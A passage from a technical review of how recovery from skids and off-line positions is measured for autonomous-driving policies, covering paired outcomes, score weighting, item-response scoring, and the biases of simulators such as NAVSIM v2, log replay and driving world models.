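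The Stanley tracker succeeds almost only in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants, where the car's rotation is already reducing the slide. In the other two quadrants, the rotation is making the slide worse. The racing-only policy recovers from some of these growing slides, probably because it had to end many drifts on the track. The recovery-only policy struggles with them, so most of its successes must come from elsewhere on the map. I expect a safety system would take over mostly when a slide is growing, which would favour the racing-only policy.

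Paired outcomes preserve this kind of difference. They record, for each start state, which of two controllers recovered. The published counts are detailed enough to work them out for the transferred policy and the Stanley tracker:

| | Stanley recovers | Stanley fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred policy recovers | 37 | 72 |
| Transferred policy fails | 1 | 184 |

The two controllers could have totals of 109 and 38 without recovering any of the same states. The published counts also don't show how many states the racing-only and recovery-only policies both recover, so together the two policies could cover anywhere from 95 to 155 states. A car that could tell which policy suits which skid might do much better than the transferred policy if the true figure is near 155, but carrying both policies would be pointless if it is near 95.

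Pairing the results by start state also affects how strong the evidence from a difference in totals is. Suppose testers draw 294 start states at random and run both policies from each, and policy A recovers from 15 more states than policy B. If A recovers from every state B does plus 15 others, the chance of two equally good policies differing that consistently is below one in 10,000. If A alone recovers from 60 states and B alone from 45, two equally good policies would show a gap at least that large about 17% of the time.

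### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The 38 states from which the Stanley tracker recovers make up 13% of the grid. Ilie and colleagues treat them as the easier states and the other 256 as the harder ones. If mild skids are much more common than severe ones on real roads, a tester might want the easier states to count for more:

score = w × (share of easier states recovered) + (1 − w) × (share of harder states recovered)

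The transferred policy recovers from 37 of the 38 easier states and 72 of the 256 harder ones, while the tracker recovers from all 38 of the easier states and none of the harder ones.

| Weight on the easier states | Stanley tracker | Transferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (as in the grid) | 0.129 | 0.371 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 95% | 0.950 | 0.939 |

The ranking reverses once the easier states have more than about 91% of the weight, even though neither controller has changed. A weight of 95% could be reasonable if nearly all real skids are mild.

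But the comparison favours the tracker, because a state counts as "easier" if the tracker recovers from it. The tracker therefore gets a perfect score on the heavily weighted group by definition. If the easier states were instead the 109 from which the transferred policy recovers, that policy would score 0.950 with 95% of the weight on those states, and the tracker would score 0.323. The reversal in the table also depends on a single state. If the transferred policy had recovered from all 38, no choice of weights would have put the tracker ahead.

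Testers can avoid this by defining the groups before the test, without reference to any controller being tested. For skids, they could group starting states by ranges of sideslip and yaw rate, and weight each range by how often cars enter it. Until someone has measured those frequencies, publishing the results for each group is more honest than choosing weights and publishing one number.

### Why the better controller can look slower

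Mean recovery time covers only successful attempts. Suppose controller A recovers from ten easy skids in 0.5 s each and fails on ten hard ones. Controller B takes 0.4 s on each easy skid and also recovers from the hard ones, in 2 s each. B is better in every case, but its mean time is 1.2 s and A's is 0.5 s.

Something similar happened on the physical car. From the medium start state, the mean recovery time was 0.61 s for the Stanley tracker and 0.71 s for the transferred policy. But the tracker's mean covers four recoveries in 30 runs, presumably from the mildest versions of that skid, while the policy's covers 28 recoveries in 29 runs.

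In simulation, the recovery-only policy averaged 0.45 s per recovery and the transferred policy 0.74 s. On the 38 easier states, the recovery-only policy recovered from 36 and the transferred policy from 37, with almost identical average times of 0.352 s and 0.347 s. The gap comes from the harder states, where the recovery-only policy averaged 0.51 s over 58 recoveries and the transferred policy 0.94 s over 72.

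These averages can't show whether the transferred policy recovers more slowly from a hard skid. If it recovered from the same 58 states just as fast, the 14 additional states would have to take about 2.7 s each to produce its average. That is possible, but Ilie and colleagues think part of the gap is real, because policies trained on racing keep some drifting behaviour that slows recovery.

A few slow recoveries can also distort the mean. One variant of the recovery-only policy, which trained on gradually larger skids, averaged 1.38 s, but half of its recoveries took 0.46 s or less. The shares of all attempts that recover within 0.5 s, 1 s and 2 s would be more useful than a mean. These shares include failed attempts, so failing on the hard cases can't improve a controller's figures.

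### Repairs that cost ordinary driving

Recovery tests that start only from known failures also miss new failures in scenarios the policy used to handle safely. In the nuPlan test by Guan and Li, ordinary retraining repaired 45.5% of the original policy's failures, almost as many as their edit, but made 40.5% of the previously safe scenarios unsafe. Across all the previously safe scenarios, retraining made the driving more efficient but sharply lowered the policy's scores for risk, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.

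At these rates of repair and new failure, retraining would reduce total failures only if the original policy failed in more than about 47% of the scenarios it encountered. Nobody would deploy a policy that failed that often, so the 45.5% repair rate is nearly irrelevant unless the rate of new failures is reported with it.

### Why a larger recoverable set is not always better

Since Guan and Li define a recoverable set for every policy, it is tempting to compare policies by the size of that set. This doesn't work, because the set contains only states outside the policy's own feasible set. Take 1,000 states that are safe at the moment of testing:

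| | Safe without help | Recoverable with help | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Policy B | 950 | 40 | 10 |

Policy A has by far the larger recoverable set, but only because there are so many states from which it is not safe on its own. An empty recoverable set, which gives a score of zero, can mean either that the policy is safe from all 1,000 states, so none are left to recover, or that it is safe from none of them, so there is no safe state to bring the car back to.

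The feasible and recoverable sets together are a better basis for comparison. In the example, they cover 900 states for A and 990 for B. If a policy's feasible set grows without losing any states, the combined set cannot shrink, because every earlier route back still leads to safety. But the combined figure counts states where the policy needs rescuing the same as feasible states, so testers should report the feasible set separately.

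Ilie and colleagues also aim to maximise the number of states from which the car recovers, but their count doesn't have this problem. Their recovered region has the same limits for every controller, so all the controllers are compared on the same states.

Any measure of how many states a policy can recover from depends on how the tester spaces the start states. Half the starts lie below 10 m/s if the tester spaces speeds evenly from 0 to 20 m/s, but only a quarter do if the tester spaces kinetic energies evenly over the same range. A policy that recovers from every start below 10 m/s and from none above it would score 50% on the first grid and 25% on the second.

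### Estimating ability and difficulty together

All these comparisons assume that every controller attempted the same states. Results from different laboratories rarely meet that condition. If one policy recovers from 90% of mild skids and another from 60% of severe ones, their averages don't show which is better. Item-response scoring, a method from educational testing, tries to solve this by estimating each policy's ability and each scenario's difficulty from the same set of results. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, gives a common version for tests that end in success or failure:

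P(policy j succeeds in scenario i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

Here θ_j is the policy's ability, b_i is the scenario's difficulty, and a_i, called discrimination, sets how sharply the scenario separates strong policies from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the policy succeeds half the time. With a_i = 1, a policy of ability 1 succeeds in 88% of attempts at difficulty −1 and 27% at difficulty 2. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the observed results. A policy that passes 70% of hard scenarios can then get a higher ability than one that passes 90% of easy ones.

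Kang tested item-response scoring on simulated results for ten automated vehicles in six driving environments, with 40% of the vehicle-environment combinations missing. The best vehicle appeared only in the three hardest environments, and a mediocre one only in the three easiest. Plain averages put the best vehicle second and had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the true order, while item-response scoring recovered the order exactly. The test favored item-response scoring because Kang generated the results from the same formula that the method fitted. In another simulation, where every system attempted every task, plain averages also gave the correct order.

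NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a driving competition, already uses scoring of this kind. It compares policies in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives as realistic scenes, and ranks them by a Policy Capability Score, which *Lao Siji* describes as an item-response estimate of ability. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) explain in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* that the organisers fit the score to all entries together, using results averaged over three runs of each scene. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the human driver's route, and otherwise its score depends on progress.

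Shu and colleagues won one of the challenge's two tracks. They submitted four versions of their system, all built around the same unchanged policy:

| Entry | Capability score | Mean scene score | Distance per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2444 | 0.9205 | 0.83 km |
| Lightest version | 2573 | 0.9693 | 1.77 km |
| Basic safeguards | 2548 | 0.9711 | 1.96 km |
| Second path planner and rules for the vehicle ahead | 2552 | 0.9751 | 3.55 km |
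| Full system | 2535 | 0.9763 | 2.28 km |

Each column has a different winner. The lightest version won the track but came last of the four on both other measures. However, the four versions' capability scores differ by at most 38 points, and their 95% intervals are about 300 points wide, so their order means very little. If the intervals are roughly symmetrical, the winner's interval also includes the score of the policy alone.

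The difference between the full system and the policy alone was much clearer in a paired comparison. Shu and colleagues ran both on the same 3,625 scenes from their own validation set, and the full system's mean score was 0.021 higher, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.028. NVIDIA publishes a safety metric next to the capability score, and it planned extra runs for the leading teams to reduce the effect of chance.

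Item-response scoring can also spread out systems whose plain scores are bunched near the top. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied it to safety tests for language models. On one test, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Near the top of a scale, though, such estimates depend on the few questions that some models still fail, so a wide spread doesn't mean the estimates are precise.

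For recovery tests, the method would be most useful for combining results from laboratories that share some start states. It could also show which states separate good controllers from poor ones. Kang required each system to have results on at least two items and each item to have results from at least three systems. The method adds less on the skid grid, where every controller attempted every state. Five controllers would also be too few to estimate the difficulty of 294 states with any precision.

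The more serious problem is that the formula gives each policy only one ability, so two policies with the same ability have the same predicted chance of success in every scenario. The racing-only and recovery-only policies, with 95 and 94 recoveries, would get almost the same ability. The formula would therefore predict that they handle the same skids, but the maps show that they don't. Testers could fit a separate ability for each kind of disturbance, but that takes more data. An ability score also has no direct physical meaning. Someone deciding whether to put a policy in a car needs to know its chance of recovery from a given kind of skid, which a score such as 2573 doesn't provide.

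### High scores and failed turns

A single benchmark score can leave out much of how a driving model performs. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six published driving models on 269 turns from three realistic closed-loop simulators and scored each turn separately. Four of the models had scores on the open-loop NAVSIM benchmark, where 86–95% of their planned turns succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models completed 36% of the turns on average, while replays of the recorded human drives completed 88–100%.

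The models garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, one of the three simulators, but garage completes 51% of the simulator's turns and WA-JEPA completes 68%. The HUGSIM score mainly reflects how a model responds to scripted traffic. In a quarter of the scenarios, the simulator steers another vehicle into the tested car. Failed turns account for only 8–12% of the score that models lose, so a model can be poor at turning and still rank well. The gap between 51% and 68% is also uncertain, because the HUGSIM turns come from only 22 places. The seven models in that part of the test, including one that Gao and colleagues trained, form 21 pairs, and the data clearly separate four of those pairs.

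Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts, some of them up to 0.5 m off line, 3° off heading or 1 m/s too fast or slow. The models had corrected the heading and speed errors by 10 m before the junction. Yet 69% of turns for one model, and 23% to 41% for the others, succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The successful and failed drives looked much alike on the approach and diverged inside the junction.

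To find out why, Gao and colleagues selected turns that a model normally completed and rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry. With this rotation, garage failed 3 of 17 turns, WA-JEPA 14 of 44, and their own policy 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed only when the car pointed toward the outside of the turn, while the other two failed only when it pointed toward the inside. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. They then took 71 failed turns and rotated each planned path to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°. The car completed 36 of these turns, compared with 3 when the direction of the rotation was random.

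A recovery test on a straight road would have missed this weakness, because the models corrected similar errors on the approach. A test at the junction would have understated it if it pooled outward and inward rotations. WA-JEPA fails about a third of the turns when rotated outwards and none when rotated inwards, so its pooled failure rate is 16%.

Gao and colleagues also trained their own policy to recover by pushing it off its line at junctions and teaching it to return. It then completed 23 of 27 turns with such a push, while a version with the same amount of extra training but no new data completed 14. Testing only with pushes would have hidden the results on undisturbed turns, where the recovery training brought no improvement in any of the three simulators and the pass rate on HUGSIM was about 17 percentage points below the comparison version's. The policy had learned to return by relying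 more on the route it was given, which in one simulator runs several metres off the lane at corners. In that simulator, it completed only 2 of 12 turns that it had driven cleanly before the extra training, but 11 of 12 when given an accurate route.

The choice of benchmark can also change which model scores best. Developers had trained five of the models in the study, or at least reported results for them, on one of the three simulators. Each of the five did best on its developers' simulator. On average, they completed 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared six policies' rankings on standard benchmarks with their behaviour near pedestrians at a new site, and found a rank correlation of at most 0.43 in either direction. Nobody should therefore rely on the rankings at a new site without a further test. The result doesn't prove that they are useless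 there, because with only six policies a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to stand out from chance.

### Figures for a fair comparison

Gao and colleagues recommend reporting success for each manoeuvre next to the overall score. For a recovery test, a fair comparison needs at least these figures, along with the test conditions:

- for each pair of controllers, the number of start states from which both recovered, only one did, or neither did
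- the same counts for each kind of disturbance and each kind of road, in groups that the testers defined beforehand, with the weights behind any average
- the share of all attempts that recovered within several time limits, and mean times only for states from which both controllers recovered
- the failure rate in ordinary driving, and how often each policy gets into trouble in the first place
- the number of states from which at least one controller recovered, which gives a minimum for how many were recoverable at all
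- a confidence interval for each difference, calculated from the paired outcomes

Most of this fits in one table with a row for each start state and a column for each controller. For the skid test, the table would have 294 rows and show how many states the racing-only and recovery-only policies have in common. Only the figures on ordinary driving would need a separate test.

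## Whether simulated recoveries can be trusted

Most published recovery rates come from simulators, and a simulator that is accurate for ordinary driving can still be wrong about recoveries, because they involve conditions that are rare in ordinary driving. The car may be sliding, it is often somewhere that the car that recorded the data never went, and real drivers nearby would brake or swerve in response.

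### Tyres and camera views

In the kinematic bicycle model, a simple and widely used vehicle model, the wheels always roll in the direction they point, so the car cannot skid. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and steers back to its lane along a curve with a radius of 20 m. This requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 11.25 m/s². If the tyres can supply only 8 m/s², a real car would slide wide, but the simulated one follows the curve and the tester records a recovery.

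Simulators that do model skidding can also be very inaccurate. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated J-turn, in which the car swings round to face the other way, with J-turns by a real vehicle. The yaw rate peaked at 208°/s in simulation and 40°/s in reality. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration, but only about a tenth of the real peak roll. Part of the gap may come from the manoeuvre itself, since the real vehicle turned more evenly. Errors like these could still make a spin look harder to stop than it is and hide the risk of a rollover.

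Simulating a recovery for a policy that drives by camera also requires images from positions where no camera recorded the street. Software can reconstruct the street from a recorded drive and render it from a new position, but the images tend to get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. A policy might then fail because of a smeared lane edge that it would have recognised on a real road. Reconstructions can also be too clean. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) exclude scenes with water droplets or flare on the lens from their test, though these could make a real recovery harder.

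One way to handle unreliable images is to separate out the results that depend on them. *AETHER* (2026), a simulator built from reconstructed scenes, marks the steps at which its images can be trusted. Only 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened at such steps, and *AETHER* counts only those as failures of the policy.

### What goes wrong in log replay

In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the tested car does. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 15 m/s with another car 20 m behind. After a skid, the policy brakes at 3 m/s² until the car slows to 6 m/s, and steers back into its lane. Nobody skidded in the recording, so the car behind continues at 15 m/s. The gap shrinks to 6.5 m in three seconds, and the replayed car hits the tested one about 0.7 s later. A real driver who braked equally hard after a one-second delay would have ended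 up 11 m behind.

Such collisions are common. When *AETHER* tested four policies under log replay, 39–47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car drove into the tested one. Nearly all of these (98%) were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s². When the other cars could react, these collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were the tested car's own fault rose from 113 to 139, but that change is small enough to be chance.

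A tester could ignore collisions from behind, but the collision still spoils the run, so the tester can't learn whether the car would have recovered. This probably affects recovery tests more than ordinary ones, since a car in trouble usually slows down.

Log replay can also make recovery look too easy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that cuts in narrowly ahead of a replayed car. The replayed car holds its course, so the manoeuvre looks safe, but a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve and cause a different collision.

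There are still practical reasons to use log replay. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, chose it for a benchmark of busy junctions because simulating every road user's reactions would take too much computing. They also consider existing models of reactive traffic immature and sometimes unstable at dense junctions.

The usual reactive alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model, whose cars adjust their speed but never swerve. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these cars with learned ones that can also steer around trouble:

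| What drives the tested car | Score with rule-based traffic | Score with learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Diffusion-Planner, a learned policy | 83.2 | 88.5 |

The rule-based traffic apparently penalised even the human driver for conflicts that real drivers had resolved. But Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite bias in a similar experiment. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that their learned traffic lowered scores by different amounts for different planners and changed the ranking. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on both the policy and the traffic model. Someone testing recovery can at least run each start state with two kinds of traffic and report how many outcomes change.

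### How NAVSIM v2 restarts a policy

NAVSIM v2 is a public benchmark that tests policies from disturbed positions without a full closed-loop simulation. Cao and colleagues call the method pseudo-simulation. It has two stages:

1. The policy receives real camera images, the car's speed and recent motion, and a command such as "left". It plans a path for the next 4 s. A simplified simulation with the kinematic bicycle model moves the car along that path. Other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and pedestrians repeat their recorded motion.
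2. The policy then receives images from a set of restarts, which are positions the car might have reached after those 4 s. It plans a new 4 s path from each one, and the simulation scores these paths in the same way.

Cao and colleagues prepare the restarts beforehand, so every policy gets the same ones. The restarts are placed around the point that the human driver reached, spaced every 0.5 m sideways, up to 2 m on each side, and every 5 m along the road. Each restart takes its heading and recent motion from a similar human drive, and these must be within 20° and 1 m/s of the recorded driver's. They discard any restart where the car would already be in a collision, off the road, on the wrong side or running a red light.

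These disturbances are mild. The last rule excludes a car that has strayed into the oncoming lane, although that is a natural case for a recovery test. The bicycle model cannot represent skids.

The images come from 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many soft-edged coloured blobs. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and the software can then render the street from other viewpoints. This takes one to two hours per scene.

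Each path gets a score between 0 and 1. A collision or another serious violation can reduce it to zero, and progress, safety margins, lane keeping and comfort determine the rest. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the restart scores. If the first plan ends at x̂ and a restart begins at xᵢ, the restart's weight is

wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / (2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1

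divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose a plan ends exactly at the middle restart in a row of nine. With distances in metres, the shares are:

| Distance of the restart from the plan's end | Share of the restart score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 63% |
| 0.5 m | 18% on each side |
| 1 m | 0.4% on each side |
| 1.5 m or 2 m | less than 0.001% each |

A policy could fail from every restart 1 m or more from where it planned to be and lose less than one point out of 100 in this stage. The narrow weighting makes sense for predicting ordinary driving, since a good policy rarely ends up 2 m from its planned position. Cao and colleagues also found that narrow weights matched closed-loop results best. But the unweighted results for each offset are more useful for judging recovery.

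### How well the scores match closed-loop driving

Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation with 8 s closed-loop runs in the nuPlan simulator, using 83 planners (37 rule-based and 46 learned). The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.83 when pseudo-simulation was replaced by a single plan without restarts. With a quarter of the restarts, the correlation stayed above 0.85.

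That is a good result, but it does not test the rendered images. The planners in this comparison received exact positions and maps, because nuPlan does not simulate cameras. They were also variants of five basic designs, and both tests used the same rule-based traffic. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 models in CARLA and found that the score from the first version of NAVSIM, which has no restarts, predicted closed-loop driving less well than it had on nuPlan.

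Cao and colleagues checked the images separately, with one policy that had trained only on real ones:

| Images | Accuracy in recognising the scene | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, on the recorded path | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, on the recorded path | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, at the restarts | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering alone hardly changed the planning score, but moving the car lowered it by 17 points. Recognition was about as accurate at the restarts as on the path, so the drop more likely came from moving the car than from rendering errors at the new positions. This is reassuring for offsets of up to 2 m, but the evidence comes from a single policy.

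The public leaderboard shows a similar pattern. For a camera-based policy called LTFv6, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.5 in the first stage to 79.8 at the restarts. For DrivoR, another camera-based policy, it fell only from 99.1 to 92.3.

### A plan that the policy never revises

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) objects that NAVSIM v2 queries the policy once and scores a plan the policy never revises. NAVSIM v2 actually queries the policy once at each start, but the objection still holds because a real policy replans several times a second, and the car follows only the beginning of each plan.

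Suppose a car is 1 m off its line, and each plan its policy makes goes straight for one second before steering back. NAVSIM v2 would follow one whole plan and count this as a recovery. On the road, the policy would make a new plan every half second, so the car would never reach the part where it steers back. NAVSIM v2 can also underrate a policy whose first plan is poor, because the policy might correct it half a second later.

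A policy can also score well without seeing current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored information from earlier drives through the same place. The modified policy could not see the cars around it, yet it scored 45.0 on NAVSIM v2, compared with 46.7 with cameras. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, it scored 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras. Löwens and colleagues point out that a car's initial speed and acceleration often reveal that the recorded driver was already braking, and that the restarts begin from legal positions. A policy that cannot see a van has little chance of getting out of its way except by luck, so NAVSIM v2 scores are weak evidence that a policy can recover from dangers caused by other vehicles.

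The case for the restart test is still strong. It needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for nuPlan's closed-loop simulation, and testers can compute the restart plans in parallel. Every policy faces the same restarts, so testers can compare policies restart by restart. By contrast, Wang and colleagues report that repeated CARLA runs of one model can differ by about five points.

Closed-loop tests can mislead as well. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaces the policy's steering with steering towards the next point on the route, in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. This override can correct the car's drift or suppress a swerve around an obstacle. When they turned it off on a set of ten routes, the UniAD policy's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the VAD policy's score stayed at about 52. A recovery test with the standard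 controller would have attributed some of the controller's corrections to UniAD.

NAVSIM v2 is therefore a reasonable way to find policies that don't plan a way back from a small offset. Policies that pass still need a closed-loop test in which they alone steer the car.

### Simulators that learned from safe drives

A newer kind of simulator, called a world model, is a neural network that generates video of what the car's camera would show if the car followed a given path. It learns from recorded drives, almost all of which end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias, because the recordings contain many dangerous moments that someone escaped but almost none that ended in a crash.

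To measure the bias, the researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents. They gave each model one image from shortly before the collision and the path the camera car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, respectively.

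In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the collision didn't happen in these models' videos because either the camera car left its specified path, for instance by stopping, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In other videos, the other vehicle changed course or faded from view. A recovery test would then credit the policy with braking it never ordered, or with avoiding a vehicle that had disappeared.

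The remedy was to train a new model on crashes too. About half of its training data was routine driving and half was dashcam footage, most of it showing crashes. The training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. The new model generated a collision in 86% of the accident scenes. On 50 collision-free clips from the same dashcam collection, it generated a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each older model. On 100 ordinary drives from another collection, no model generated false collisions in more than 1%.

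The effect on a recovery rate could be very large. Let R be the true rate, h the share of real crashes that the simulator reproduces, and f the share of safe runs in which it adds a false crash. The measured rate is then

R(1 − f) + (1 − R)(1 − h)

If the dashcam figures carried over to recovery attempts, two policies would get these results:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
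| True recovery rate | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Measured with GEM | 92% | 96% | 4 points |
| Measured with the new model | 45% | 76% | 31 points |

The older model would make both policies look excellent and nearly hide the difference between them.

The researchers also used the models to choose between two planned paths in 200 NAVSIM scenes where only one path succeeded. The average score of the chosen paths was 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the new model, while always choosing correctly would have given 0.959. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, they compared each model's choices with the human driver's. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model favoured braking at all 30 decision points and Vista at nine. Before that, the new model favoured braking unnecessarily at three of 30 points, each time just before the dummy moved.

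None of these experiments tested recovery, because no policy drove in the generated video. The new model takes 23 s to generate a 25-frame clip, so an attempt with 40 decisions would take about 15 minutes if every decision needed a new clip. That is too slow for use in a moving car but manageable in a laboratory. The model's single forward-facing camera is a bigger limitation for recovery tests, since a car sliding sideways may hit something outside the camera's view.

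### What could validate a recovery score

Four kinds of evidence could show whether simulated recoveries match real ones:

| Evidence | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between simulators | Comparisons of ordinary driving scores | The same recovery attempts in two independent simulators |
| Scale-model runs | Skid recovery at one-tenth scale, and tests of ordinary driving | Severe skids, other traffic and onboard sensing |
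| Full-size track tests | A few recoveries and stunt manoeuvres, and tests of ordinary driving | Recovery rates from the same start states on the track and in simulation |
| Road incidents | Scattered reports of crashes and bad stops | Records of successful recoveries |

Agreement between simulators is the easiest evidence to obtain and the easiest to overrate. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that its world model ranks policies in the same order as a simulator built from reconstructed scenes, and concludes that the model is a faithful substitute for the real world. That conclusion depends on the reconstruction being accurate, which is most plausible near the recorded path. If neither simulator models skidding, their agreement is no evidence of how a policy handles a skid.

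Tests on small vehicles involve real tyres and real delays, unlike simulations. In one-tenth-scale runs by Ilie and colleagues, two controllers ranked in the same order as in their simulation, at least for moderate skids. Aich and colleagues also used small vehicles to check their measures of ordinary driving, and they list full-size tests as future work.

The eight recoveries in the rain by Berrueta and colleagues show that a recovery system can work on full-size vehicles, but not whether a simulator would have predicted its success rate. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) comes closer to testing this, though only for ordinary driving. It reports that its policies ranked in the same order on a full-size vehicle as in simulation, although their success rates had already fallen within simulation when they received more realistic camera input. If the same is true of recovery tests, a simulator might rank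 policies correctly but give the wrong success rates.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares how one steering model drives at 20 km/h on a real street, in a plain simulation of that street, and in a simulation with images rendered by Gaussian splatting. The same comparison could test recovery by starting the car 1 m off its line in all three settings. About 60 runs from one start state would measure a recovery rate of 80% to within roughly ten percentage points. Running these tests with a real car seems feasible for small offsets at low speed on a closed track, though severe skids and conflicts with other vehicles would need dummies or soft targets.

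Road incidents are the only evidence that includes real traffic, but public reports rarely cover incidents from which the vehicle recovered. An operator that saved the vehicle's data whenever danger arose could rebuild every case in a simulator, including those from which the vehicle recovered, and check whether the same version of the policy recovered about as often there as on the road.
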